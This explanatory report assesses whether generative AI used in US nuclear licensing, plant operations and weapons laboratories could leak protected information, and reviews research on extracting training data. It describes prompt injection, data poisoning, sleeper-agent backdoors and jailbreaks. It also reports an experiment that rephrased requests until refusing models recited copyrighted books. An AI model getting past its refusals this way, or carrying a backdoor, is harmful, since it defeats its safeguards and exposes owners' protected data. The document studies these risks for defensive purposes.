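# Security of generative AI models as a route for adversaries to obtain nuclear secrets

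## What is a nuclear secret, and how could an AI system leak one?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or code in response to a request. Most of those used in offices are large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to continue a passage plausibly. Nuclear companies, regulators and, in the United States, weapons laboratories now use them to search engineering records, draft applications for reactor permits and support research. Many of the documents involved are public, but governments restrict others because they could help someone build a nuclear weapon, steal nuclear material or attack a plant. Critics argue that a hostile state or armed group could obtain the restricted documents through the models, the software around them or the firms that supply them.

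Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, distinguish nuclear safety (preventing accidents and unintended releases of radiation) from security (stopping theft and deliberate releases) and safeguards (stopping the military use of civil technology, mostly by accounting for nuclear material). Secrecy is a tool of security. It also serves the aim of safeguards, because a country needs know-how as well as material to build a weapon. Despite its name, the US legal category Safeguards Information belongs to security. It covers information about guards, alarms and fences, and is unrelated to international safeguards inspections.

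### The classes of protected information

American law has no single category of nuclear secret. It has several, which overlap, and each has its own permitted readers.

Restricted Data, which would include the measurements of a warhead component, is the class closest to what most people imagine as a nuclear secret. The Code of Federal Regulations (*10 C.F.R. Part 810*) defines it as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Most of what an engineer needs to know about ordinary power reactors was declassified long ago, but much about uranium enrichment remains Restricted Data. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security*, a reader needs a "Q" or "L" clearance at or above the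 document's level and a "need to know", meaning that the person's work requires it. The commission (NRC) licenses civil reactors and sees less of this material than the weapons laboratories do, but it may treat an unrepaired weakness in a plant's defences as classified even if the plant is not a classified facility.

Safeguards Information is unclassified but protected by statute. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists what it includes, such as alarm layouts, lock combinations, patrol routes, and the size and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. Some items are protected only for a time. The schedule of a spent fuel shipment stops being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in its series. Other items are protected because of how a document describes them. A list of pumps and valves is ordinary engineering information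 until a security plan identifies them as vital to the plant's physical protection. Readers don't need a clearance, but they must have a need to know, undergo an FBI criminal history check and be found trustworthy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that people handle Safeguards Information much like Confidential material, the lowest grade of classified information.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, or UCNI, looks similar, but federal regulations (*10 C.F.R. Part 1017*) limit it to atomic energy defence programmes. It is therefore found at Department of Energy weapons sites and would not normally appear in a power company's files. The department's 2010 leaflet *What Is UCNI?* gives escort vehicle procedures and specifications for critical processing equipment as examples. UCNI also includes some weapons information that was once Restricted Data. The people allowed to see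 it are mostly federal employees and contractors who need it for their work. They don't need a clearance, and some foreign citizens qualify.

Controlled nuclear technology is unclassified know-how that a US rule, 10 CFR Part 810, bars people from passing to foreign countries or foreign citizens without authorisation. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* mentions reactor designs, fuel specifications and operating data. The rule does not cover a plant's diesel generators and switchyard. American citizens and permanent residents may exchange the technology among themselves inside the country, but an engineer in Ohio who holds an Indian passport and no green card counts as a foreign recipient under the rule. A French or Japanese company can receive a good deal of the technology under a standing authorisation, while transfers to a company in India often need specific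 permission. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology need specific permission whatever the destination.

Proprietary design information is a company's commercial secret, such as the test results behind a new fuel rod. The company gives it to the regulator with a request to withhold it from the public. NRC staff and anyone the company chooses may read it, subject to Part 810 if the reader is foreign. Britain's nearest equivalent to the American security classes is Sensitive Nuclear Information, a legal category for information about civil nuclear sites and materials that needs protection for national security reasons.

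The American rules are changing. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed one provision on withholding confidential submissions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In June 2026 the commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed changes to the handling of Safeguards Information and to the commission's rules on classified material.

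One document can belong to several classes at once. A drawing of a reactor coolant pump may be both proprietary and controlled under Part 810, while the same company's price list is only proprietary. Combining documents can also change which class the information belongs to, an effect that specialists call compilation. Before officials remove a document from the Safeguards Information class, they must consider whether a reader could combine it with other unprotected material to work out something protected. Under Part 810, a company may freely discuss public NRC documents with a foreign customer, but the Department of Energy warns that the company's own unpublished interpretation of them may be controlled. A language model does this kind of combining quickly when it reads thousands of documents and writes a synthesis.

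The meaning of "leak" also depends on the class of information. A patrol timetable would help a saboteur but not a weapons designer, and the reverse is true of centrifuge data. A company can break Part 810 by giving an unauthorised foreign technician electronic access to reactor data, even if the technician means no harm. Security officers call it a spill when protected information reaches a system not approved to hold it, even if no outsider sees it there.

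### What is public in a licensing file

A licensing document is a report, such as a safety analysis, that a company submits to a regulator to obtain or keep permission to build or run a nuclear facility. ITPro's *Microsoft is using AI to get its nuclear projects approved* reports that NuScale, a developer of small reactors, produced a 12,000-page application with two million pages of supporting documentation. Documents this long give companies a reason to want software that can read and write them.

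Much of an American reactor's regulatory file is public. Anyone, including rival vendors and foreign governments, can download long descriptions of American reactors from ADAMS, the NRC's online library. The library leaves out the sensitive parts. Vendors commonly file a technical report twice, once in full for the regulator's staff and once with the commercially sensitive passages blanked out. Security plans are submitted as separate enclosures, and the cover letter may be marked as needing no protection once it is detached. An engineering or safety analysis can also become Safeguards Information if disclosing its site-specific detail would significantly raise the likelihood of theft or sabotage.

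A model trained only on ADAMS therefore holds little that an adversary could not download, apart from what compiling the documents might reveal. The exposure begins when someone adds the withheld versions and the enclosures. In paper files, these are kept physically separate and each page is marked. If an engineer loads a whole project folder into an AI system, that separation is lost unless the software preserves it.

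### Where information sits in an AI system

*Microsoft AI for Nuclear Licensing*, a 2024 slide presentation by Babayan, describes Microsoft's early plan for an AI licensing assistant. An engineer asks for a section of an application. Software then retrieves material from past licensing records, project data and company files, adds it to the request, and sends both to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and to smaller specialised models. The system returns a draft for a person to check. Protected information could be held at five points in such a system.

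Before a model is trained, somebody has to collect, clean and store the documents it will learn from, called the training files. During training, software shows the model a passage piece by piece, compares its guess at the next piece with the real one, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the next guess will be slightly better. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights don't store the documents as files, but the model may still be able to reproduce a passage word for word, particularly one that occurred many times in the training files. Recovering such text, by questioning the model or by analysing its weights, is called training-data extraction.

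Few nuclear organisations would train a large model from scratch. They can instead fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of documents. Or they can leave its weights unchanged and use retrieval, in which software searches an index for documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. The context is everything the model is given for one answer, including instructions, retrieved documents and the question.

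The choice between fine-tuning and retrieval greatly affects secrecy. A retrieval system can check at each search whether the user is allowed to open a document, and an administrator can delete a file from the index to keep it out of future answers. Fine-tuning allows neither, because every user queries the same weights and nobody can cleanly remove one report from them. However, a retrieval index holds the documents in full, so a thief who copies it gets all of them without having to extract anything from a model.

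The last place a secret can remain is in the AI service's stored records, which are easy to overlook. AI services often keep conversations so that users can return to them, and logs so that staff can trace faults or investigate misuse. Babayan proposed to draft whole documents by sending many calls to the model in parallel. A single request from an engineer could then send company data through the provider's servers many times, and each pass might leave a record.

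| Where information sits | Who can reach it | How it might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | Staff who prepare the data; whoever stores it | Theft, or a copy left on an unapproved system |
| Weights | Whoever runs the model; users, indirectly, through its answers | Training-data extraction; theft of the weights |
| Retrieval index | Administrators; every user whose permissions reach a document | Permissions set too loosely; theft of the index |
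| Context | The user; the servers that run the model | Hidden instructions that make the model disclose what it is reading |
| Stored conversations and logs | The user; the employer's administrators; in some services, provider staff | Account theft, a breach, or records kept longer than anyone intended |

The hidden instructions in the table are known as prompt injection. An attacker writes a command into a web page, an email or a report, and the model reads it and follows it as if it came from the user. The harm depends on what the system can do next. A chatbot that only displays text to an authorised engineer has no obvious way to send a secret to a stranger, but an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools such as searching files, sending messages or running code, may well be able to.

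Attackers can also plant material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

### The AI Now argument

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that using generative AI in nuclear licensing endangers nuclear secrets. Most of the report deals with reactor safety and radiation limits, and the argument about secrecy takes up only a few pages. It says that licensing tools need data that are not public, that models retain what they are trained on, that nobody has solved the problem of attacks on models, and that nobody can fully trust AI providers and their supply chains. It adds that leaked know-how would help weapons spread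 and that existing controls do not cover the danger. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the tools need non-public data, which looks right for proprietary and export-controlled design data. They quote Babayan's statement that generative AI needs "real-time and project specific data" and take it as a signal that AI providers require regulators and licensees to hand over nuclear secrets. That statement is poor evidence about secrets, because it heads a slide about flood and earthquake history, and the data on the slide are geographical and seismic records. The same presentation gives better evidence when Babayan adds company datasets and internal documents, connects them to fine-tuned models, and puts the whole arrangement in a government cloud labelled as compliant with Part 810. A supplier has little reason to advertise that compliance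 unless it expects controlled nuclear technology to pass through. Idaho National Laboratory likewise describes its Microsoft-built tool as ingesting engineering and safety documents. Babayan's slides do not mention Safeguards Information or Restricted Data.

A laboratory that runs a copy of a model on its own machines can withhold from the developer any secrets it uses in training or enters as inputs. Guerra and Khlaaf are therefore wrong to infer from OpenAI's partnership with the US national laboratories that OpenAI must receive sensitive secrets for weapons work.

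Guerra and Khlaaf write that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will embed representations of those data and, with them, potential nuclear capabilities. This claim combines two risks. Someone might recover passages from the training documents, or the model might become better at nuclear engineering and help whoever asks. For recovery, Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on diffusion models, which generate pictures. Evidence from language models is needed to establish whether one would reproduce a reactor report. The claim also applies only if the model is trained or fine-tuned on the sensitive data. A company that uses only retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, and its risks lie in the index, the context and the logs.

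To show that attacks on AI models remain unsolved, Guerra and Khlaaf cite research on "jailbreaks" that defeat a model's refusals, the poisoning of training data gathered from the web, and "sleeper agents", which are models with a backdoor that survives later safety training. They conclude from a 2023 paper on jailbreaks that an attacker can always construct an attack that transfers across all generative AI models. No single experiment could establish that, but their argument needs only the weaker claim that determined attackers keep finding ways through. The larger problem is that they don't explain how hostile actors could use these attacks to learn about proprietary designs, the fuel cycle or enrichment. A jailbreak can expose a secret only if it is already in the model's weights or context, and a poisoned model needs some way to pass information out.

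They distrust providers for three reasons. Commercial models are built with unknown data sources and untraceable human labour, whereas nuclear engineering requires a record of where every component came from. Sensitive data would be stored in the provider's cloud. And AI companies, they argue, lack the expertise to recognise a nuclear secret or manage its misuse. The traceability argument is strong, because a customer who cannot find out what went into a model has no good way to rule out poisoning. The expertise argument is weaker, at least for government information, because the customer is responsible for recognising it first. At the Department of Energy, for example, an employee who suspects that a document contains UCNI must send it to a designated reviewing official before it leaves the organisation, though this check offers no protection if a hurried employee pastes the text into a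 chatbot first.

The word "secrets" is used for everything from fuel data to weapons research, but these differ in how much they would help weapons spread if leaked. Guerra and Khlaaf call the knowledge, technology and materials behind power plants and weapons "analogous", and give this as the reason export controls exist. The two do overlap in enrichment and in reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and Part 810 is strictest in those areas. Most of the information in a reactor application has much less overlap with weapons work. A stolen analysis of cooling pumps, for example, might be very valuable to a competitor but of little use to a bomb programme.

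The last link in the argument is that legislatures and nuclear regulators have not dealt with the inadequacy of present safeguards and export controls for generative AI. Verma and Williams similarly observe that the nuclear sector is adopting AI largely without a governance framework, though they credit the NRC with a strategic plan. Existing law still applies to AI systems. Part 810 covers technology transfers whether by letter, by lecture or through a cloud server, and the Safeguards Information rule already restricts which computers may process such information. But there may be no rule that addresses model weights, retrieval or logs by name.

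Guerra and Khlaaf cite no case in which nuclear information escaped through a model. In their chapters on licensing and proliferation, they apply general AI security research to the nuclear setting and mostly describe what could happen. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* later asked the federal government to prohibit generative AI in permitting because even minute errors can compromise safety. The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because an organisation that lost Restricted Data this way might never notice, and would be unlikely to disclose the loss if it did. But without such a case, the argument about secrecy depends on experiments on other models, with other people's documents.

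## Which nuclear organisations use generative AI, and what information do they give it?

Guerra and Khlaaf claim that nuclear organisations must give secrets to AI companies to get useful tools. Whether this is true depends on what each tool does with the organisation's documents and whose computers it runs on.

*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States had been offered AI tools and that most had accepted. The tools search records and help with paperwork, but are not used in running the reactors.

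### Drafting licensing documents

The fullest public account comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which has worked with Microsoft since 2025 on a drafting tool much like the one in Babayan's slides. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) describes using the tool to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter covered DOME, a real test building at the laboratory, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside it.

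The team gave the tool descriptions of the building's systems, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation, an analysis of how equipment might fail, and design descriptions of the reactor's core, cooling and controls. They list no security plans. They don't say how the laboratory had marked the documents, so it is unclear whether any fell under Part 810. But a company applying to build a real reactor would have to supply the same kinds of document, and many would be proprietary, export-controlled or both.

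The tool retrieved passages from this material, and no model was trained on it. To build its index, the tool split the documents into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the text. In the version that Idaho tested, both the writing model and the search model were standard commercial products. People in this industry often say "trained on" when they mean "able to look up". A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail had described the Idaho project's AI as trained on a huge trove of successful applications, and Babayan also spoke of training on past licensing data.

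The tool ran in an account that the laboratory controlled on Azure Government, a separate Microsoft cloud for US government customers, so Microsoft's machines held the documents. Microsoft also helped to install the tool.

The team also connected the tool to a live project database. The connector passes on the user's login, so the database treats every request as coming from that person. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe no comparable check on documents, which users can upload once and link to several writing projects. This does no harm with a hypothetical reactor, but DOME exists to host experimental reactors from industry, so someone will have to make sure that one developer's files never appear in a competitor's draft.

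Safety analysts who reviewed the chapter estimated that it would halve the time needed to write one by hand. They also found that it included equipment from other types of reactor and a power output far too large for a microreactor. In a section that the team examined separately, the tool gave the building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the design document gave 5,500. The draft also contained leftover instructions and fragments of exchanges between the tool's software agents. The software was unfinished and the fragments were harmless, but they matter for secrecy because they show that working material can pass from a model's context into a document that other people will read.

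The team also gave the same writing task to ChatGPT and to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Both gave the correct leak limit, so the team had almost certainly supplied them with design documents. The chatbots used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the government cloud region that hosted Microsoft's tool was approved only for the older GPT-4 series, so the chatbots must have run somewhere else. Sinha Roy and colleagues don't say where. Nothing suggests a spill, since their public report includes the leak limit and other design details. But the chatbots averaged 3.3 and 5 out of 5, against 2.5 for the tool in the government cloud, and a gap like that would tempt an engineer with real documents and a deadline to use the chatbots instead.

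Microsoft has told the regulator more than once that such tools work with a customer's own data. *AI For Permitting*, Lacich's presentation to an NRC workshop, listed project data and "enterprise datasets" among the material for drafting, as Babayan had done. It also names Idaho's pilot projects, which include a licence renewal for a university's reactor and a microreactor application from Radiant, a private developer. Radiant's design data would be a commercial secret, and Part 810 would probably cover much of it. It is unclear how much of this data, if any, has gone into the tool.

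A second demonstration used only open documents. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar, had converted the preliminary safety analysis for Idaho's hypothetical reactor into a 208-page document in the format of an NRC application. This took one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team would normally need. Argonne National Laboratory and Microsoft also took part. Gordian runs on Azure, but it is unclear which Azure cloud it used or who controlled the account.

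According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian uses retrieval, and its sources were safety analyses for the Idaho site, the hypothetical reactor and DOME, along with the NRC's document library and federal regulations. An expert reviewer found the output to be what one would expect of a first version. Gordian had some trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range, which is a serious confusion in a licensing document, and its draft was incomplete where the source documents were.

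In the next phase, the department wants to try approved safety analyses from willing participants, and it expects to need a secure operating environment for them. Open documents were enough to show that the method works, but the department does not expect them to be enough for production use. Idaho is also developing in-house tools, which could be used in licensing fuel fabrication plants. In-house development reduces the number of companies involved, but it doesn't by itself determine where the documents are stored.

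### Searching a plant's records

Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, keeps the documents it trains its models on separate from those the models retrieve. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the company trained its FERMI models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, using the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and has released the models for anyone to download.

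Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes this as building an AI model from scratch. Trey Lauderdale, the company's founder, told Power Magazine more specifically that the company decided it needed sentence-embedding models rather than a new large language model. These models turn passages into numbers so that software can find text with a similar meaning. They don't generate text, so nobody can simply ask one to reproduce a page. World Nuclear News gives no figure for the public share of the training data, but it is presumably close to all of it, because a company that intends to publish its models has a strong reason to leave out withheld records.

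Neutron, the company's product for individual plants, takes in private documents. It connects to a station's licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, was the first to install it. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that the plant received eight Nvidia H100 processors to run the system. Neutron uses retrieval and integrates with the plant's own systems, according to the American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*. If the system both searches the documents and writes the answers on those eight processors, the documents never have to leave the site. Nuclear Engineering International writes that Neutron retrieves answers "without leaking sensitive data", but this is the designers' intention, and it would take an independent test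 to show that they have achieved it.

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a shared assistant for plants that belong to the industry's main associations. It answers questions using NRC guidance, industry standards, technical reports and records of operating experience. These sources are less sensitive than a single plant's files, but the questions may be revealing. If an engineer asks how other plants dealt with a particular crack, whoever runs the service can infer that the engineer's plant may have one. Microsoft says Atomic Canyon operates on Azure, so NIVA may well run in the cloud, even though Diablo Canyon's system is on site.

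Atomic Canyon's competitor Nuclearn has more than 65 American partners. GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* reports that its nuclear-specific model, Gamma2, assists staff at 23 reactors, including by searching safety reports and finding the causes of faults. Customers can run it on a network cut off from the internet, on their own servers, or as a cloud service that the company describes as compliant with Part 810. It is unclear how many use the cloud service, and whether Nuclearn trained Gamma2 only on public records or also on customers' files. If it used customers' files, they would have shaped the weights that other customers use.

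### Reactor vendors and the regulator

Westinghouse, which designs reactors, is combining AI tools "built on proprietary data" with Google's cloud, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script*. It wants to make building its reactors, including the large AP1000, more efficient and repeatable. "Built on" could mean that Westinghouse trained a model on its records, or that a model looks them up. If Westinghouse trained a model on them, the weights might contain recoverable design information, and the company would have to guard them as closely as its drawings. It is also unclear whether the proprietary records are stored in Google's cloud or whether Westinghouse sends only part of the work there.

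The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could be a more attractive target than any single vendor because it receives the full versions of documents from all of them. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, the commission's chief data officer, has said AI is shortening licensing reviews. The risk depends largely on whether reviewers put unredacted submissions into these tools, which is unclear. A tool limited to public records could still compare an application with earlier ones, but it would be less useful for judging test results that a vendor asked the commission to withhold from the public.

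### The weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories can't put Restricted Data into an ordinary online chatbot. For less sensitive work, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, Sandia set up a separate instance in its own part of the Azure cloud rather than simply buying a corporate licence for ChatGPT. Employees can use it for sensitive but unclassified questions. These could include questions involving Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), though it is unclear whether Sandia allows this.

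In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that a company representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. By late August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was running o3 on a classified network as a shared resource for Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories.

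The stated purposes became more military over those months. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed basic science, medicine, energy and cybersecurity first, and described the nuclear part as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. In August, Los Alamos named research on how plutonium ages as a purpose. Staff told Vox that they might look for explosives less likely to go off when dropped, and for cheaper ways to make weapon components. Such work probably could not go far without Restricted Data.

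Cleared scientists can now show o3 some of the country's most sensitive weapons data. Vox infers that the chatbot has access to such data because it is on the classified network, but that doesn't mean it can open every weapons file there. It is unclear whether scientists paste material into the context, connect o3 to a document index, or have fine-tuned it on weapons records. The choice matters a lot to the laboratories, though little to OpenAI. If Los Alamos fine-tuned o3 on the records of one weapons project, researchers at all three laboratories, including some with no need to know about that project, could be querying the same weights.

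The move also cut off unclassified research that had been using Venado. Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, meaning Restricted Data classified at the Secret level, which it had set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA 2026). It is the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole weapons enterprise. Laboratories that design weapons and plants that make their parts can use it to share engineering tools, run simulations and analyse data. NNSA says the cloud maintains boundaries between its users, which matter because connecting many sites makes the compilation of information easier.

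NNSA did not say in its announcement where the machines are, whether Amazon's employees help to run them, or which AI models they will host. It said the cloud will house its first work for the Genesis Mission, a national programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Energy Department has offered $293 million for work on 26 scientific and technical challenges, one of which is faster deployment of nuclear energy, and it counts the Everstar demonstration towards the same effort. Genesis therefore includes work on open reactor documents as well as work on Restricted Data. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether Genesis's weapons work used agents and, if so, what they could search.

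### Does moving the model keep secrets from its maker?

Los Alamos runs the model on its own machine, so the information its staff enter mostly stays inside the laboratory. OpenAI keeps some involvement: it has promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from researchers who hold security clearances. Reviewers can hardly avoid learning something about the work. But telling a few cleared advisers about a plutonium project is very different from giving a company the project's files, and the law on Restricted Data binds those advisers as it binds the laboratory's staff.

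Diablo Canyon's system appears to work the same way, with the model on the plant's own hardware. Idaho and Sandia are harder to classify because they control their accounts but send the documents or questions through Microsoft's computers. Whether that means Microsoft has received them depends on details such as who holds the encryption keys, what maintenance staff can see and how long logs are kept. The NNSA cloud raises the same questions about Amazon, with far more sensitive data.

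Guerra and Khlaaf are largely right that these tools need non-public documents. Public records were enough to train Atomic Canyon's search models and to demonstrate Gordian, but drafting a real application or answering questions about a particular plant requires non-public documents. However, those documents don't have to go to the company that developed the model. Where the method is known, the organisation uses retrieval. Westinghouse, Nuclearn and Los Alamos may have put protected records into a model's weights.

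Organisations that run a model on the secure systems that hold their data tend to use an older one. Idaho was still testing GPT-4o in February 2026, nearly two years after its release, because nothing newer had been approved for the government cloud region. To replace o3, Los Alamos has to install another set of weights on a classified network. As outside models improve, staff become more tempted to give them documents.

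The table lists the deployments by the class of information they handle. Where an organisation has not named the class, it is inferred from the documents involved.

| Deployment | Information | What the AI does with it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Canyon's FERMI | NRC records, presumably public | Trains search models | Trained at Oak Ridge; anyone can download it |
| Everstar's Gordian | Open safety analyses and regulations | Retrieval | Azure; account holder unclear |
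| NIVA | NRC guidance and industry reports | Retrieval | Probably Azure |
| Microsoft's tool at Idaho | Building and reactor design documents; class unclear | Retrieval | Idaho's account on Azure Government |
| Neutron at Diablo Canyon | Plant records, probably including proprietary and Part 810 information | Retrieval | Processors at the plant |
| Nuclearn's Gamma2 | Plant records, probably including proprietary and Part 810 information | Searching and drafting; training data unclear | Customer's servers or Nuclearn's cloud service |
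| Westinghouse's tools | Proprietary design information, probably under Part 810 | Training or retrieval; unclear which | Partly Google's cloud |
| NRC licensing reviews | Unclear; the NRC holds public, proprietary and security documents | Unclear | Unclear |
| SandiaAI Chat | Sensitive unclassified information | Answers questions put in its context | Sandia's part of Azure |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Probably Restricted Data | Context at least; retrieval and fine-tuning unclear | Venado, on a classified network |
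| NNSA cloud | Secret Restricted Data | Unclear; will house NNSA's first Genesis work | Cloud set up with Amazon; site unclear |

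## Can an outsider recover training documents from a model?

An outsider can recover a document from a model's weights only if the model was trained on it. This risk therefore applies to Westinghouse, Nuclearn and Los Alamos, which may have trained models on protected records, but not to organisations that use only retrieval. Guerra and Khlaaf write that Westinghouse trained bertha, its licensing assistant, on the company's proprietary data. If they mean that the data was used to adjust bertha's weights, those weights may contain design information, and someone who can only type questions might be able to extract some of it.

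A model can leak training documents in several ways. In verbatim extraction, it reproduces a passage word for word, or nearly so. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document tries to determine whether it was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model assigns its wording a higher probability than similar text. This yields no new text, though a buyer of stolen papers could use it to check that they are genuine. It also works poorly on models trained on huge collections of text. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the attacks mostly did little better than guessing. Finally, a model can reveal a fact from a document, such as the pressure at which a new type of fuel rod bursts, without repeating the document's wording.

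Most experiments measure verbatim extraction, partly because it is the easiest to prove. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes verbatim extraction from memorisation, which means that the weights hold the text in some form, whether or not anyone can get it out. Much of the recent work comes from disputes over copyright, which protects an author's wording, whereas secrecy rules protect the information itself. A paraphrase that these experiments would not count could therefore still reveal a design value.

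### Why models memorise

A model can usually guess the next word of its training text from general patterns. For example, "pump" is likely to follow "reactor coolant" in almost any document. But no general pattern predicts the last digit of a measured fuel density, so training can improve the model's guess only by storing something about that number.

Repetition strengthens the effect, because each copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that when a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that occurred once. Nuclear files contain a lot of repetition, because a safety report goes through several revisions and engineers copy passages from it into later applications and answers to the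 regulator's questions.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that the share of training text a model could reproduce rose steadily with the model's size, the number of times the text appeared in the training data and the length of the prompt. A small model can still memorise some documents that a larger one does not, so a company can't assume that a small model won't reproduce a particular report.

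Fine-tuning on a small set of documents also involves repetition, because developers often run the set through the model several times. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested this with invented documents, which no model could have seen before. At first, the models could complete almost none of the endings. After enough passes, the strongest models reproduced the last 50 tokens (about 37 words) of every document they had trained on. The models still failed on invented documents left out of the training, so they were not just guessing well. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred engineering reports would be doing something very similar.

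### What researchers have recovered

In the first large demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to generate 600,000 passages. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed 604 as real training text. One contained a person's name, address and telephone number.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.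 This test is demanding because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would still get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model had at least an even chance of reproducing covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. The researchers also regenerated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. A developer's report that its model memorises little on average is therefore weak evidence about any one document.

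To rule out lucky guesses, the team repeated the test with books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage in one of these books had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders can't see their weights and the companies add safeguards against reciting training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on thirteen books in August and September 2025. The team gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more without supplying more of the text. Two of the models refused at first, so the team automatically varied the request until both complied. To avoid counting coincidences, the team ignored any near-exact match shorter than 100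 words. The table gives their best-known result, for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Refused at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. They recovered 10% or less of most other books, and none of the models continued a novel published in July 2025, after all four had been trained. But even a small percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words before it stopped at the end of the first chapter. A passage that long from a proprietary test report could include all the important results. Newer models have since replaced these four, but when Ahmed and colleagues tried again in December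 2025, three months after warning the companies, their method still worked on some of the systems.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. Researchers have used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's safeguards, then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a far larger effect. Models fine-tuned on some novels reproduced 2.5 to more than 15 times as much of other novels as an ordinary version of GPT-4o did, and in the most extreme cases 85–90% of a book.

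Cooper argues that these figures are invalid. The experimenters prompted the model with a detailed summary of each excerpt, took 100 answers, and counted every run of five words that matched the book, whereas the usual minimum is about 37 words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by chance or because the summary hinted at it, and the experimenters ran no test on books that the models had never seen. Cooper helped to develop rival measures and so is not neutral, but the missing control is a serious flaw. Cooper still accepts that some of the recovered passages, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore expose older training data, though nobody has reliably measured how much. A nuclear supplier would face this risk if it trained a model on one customer's records and then let another customer fine-tune it.

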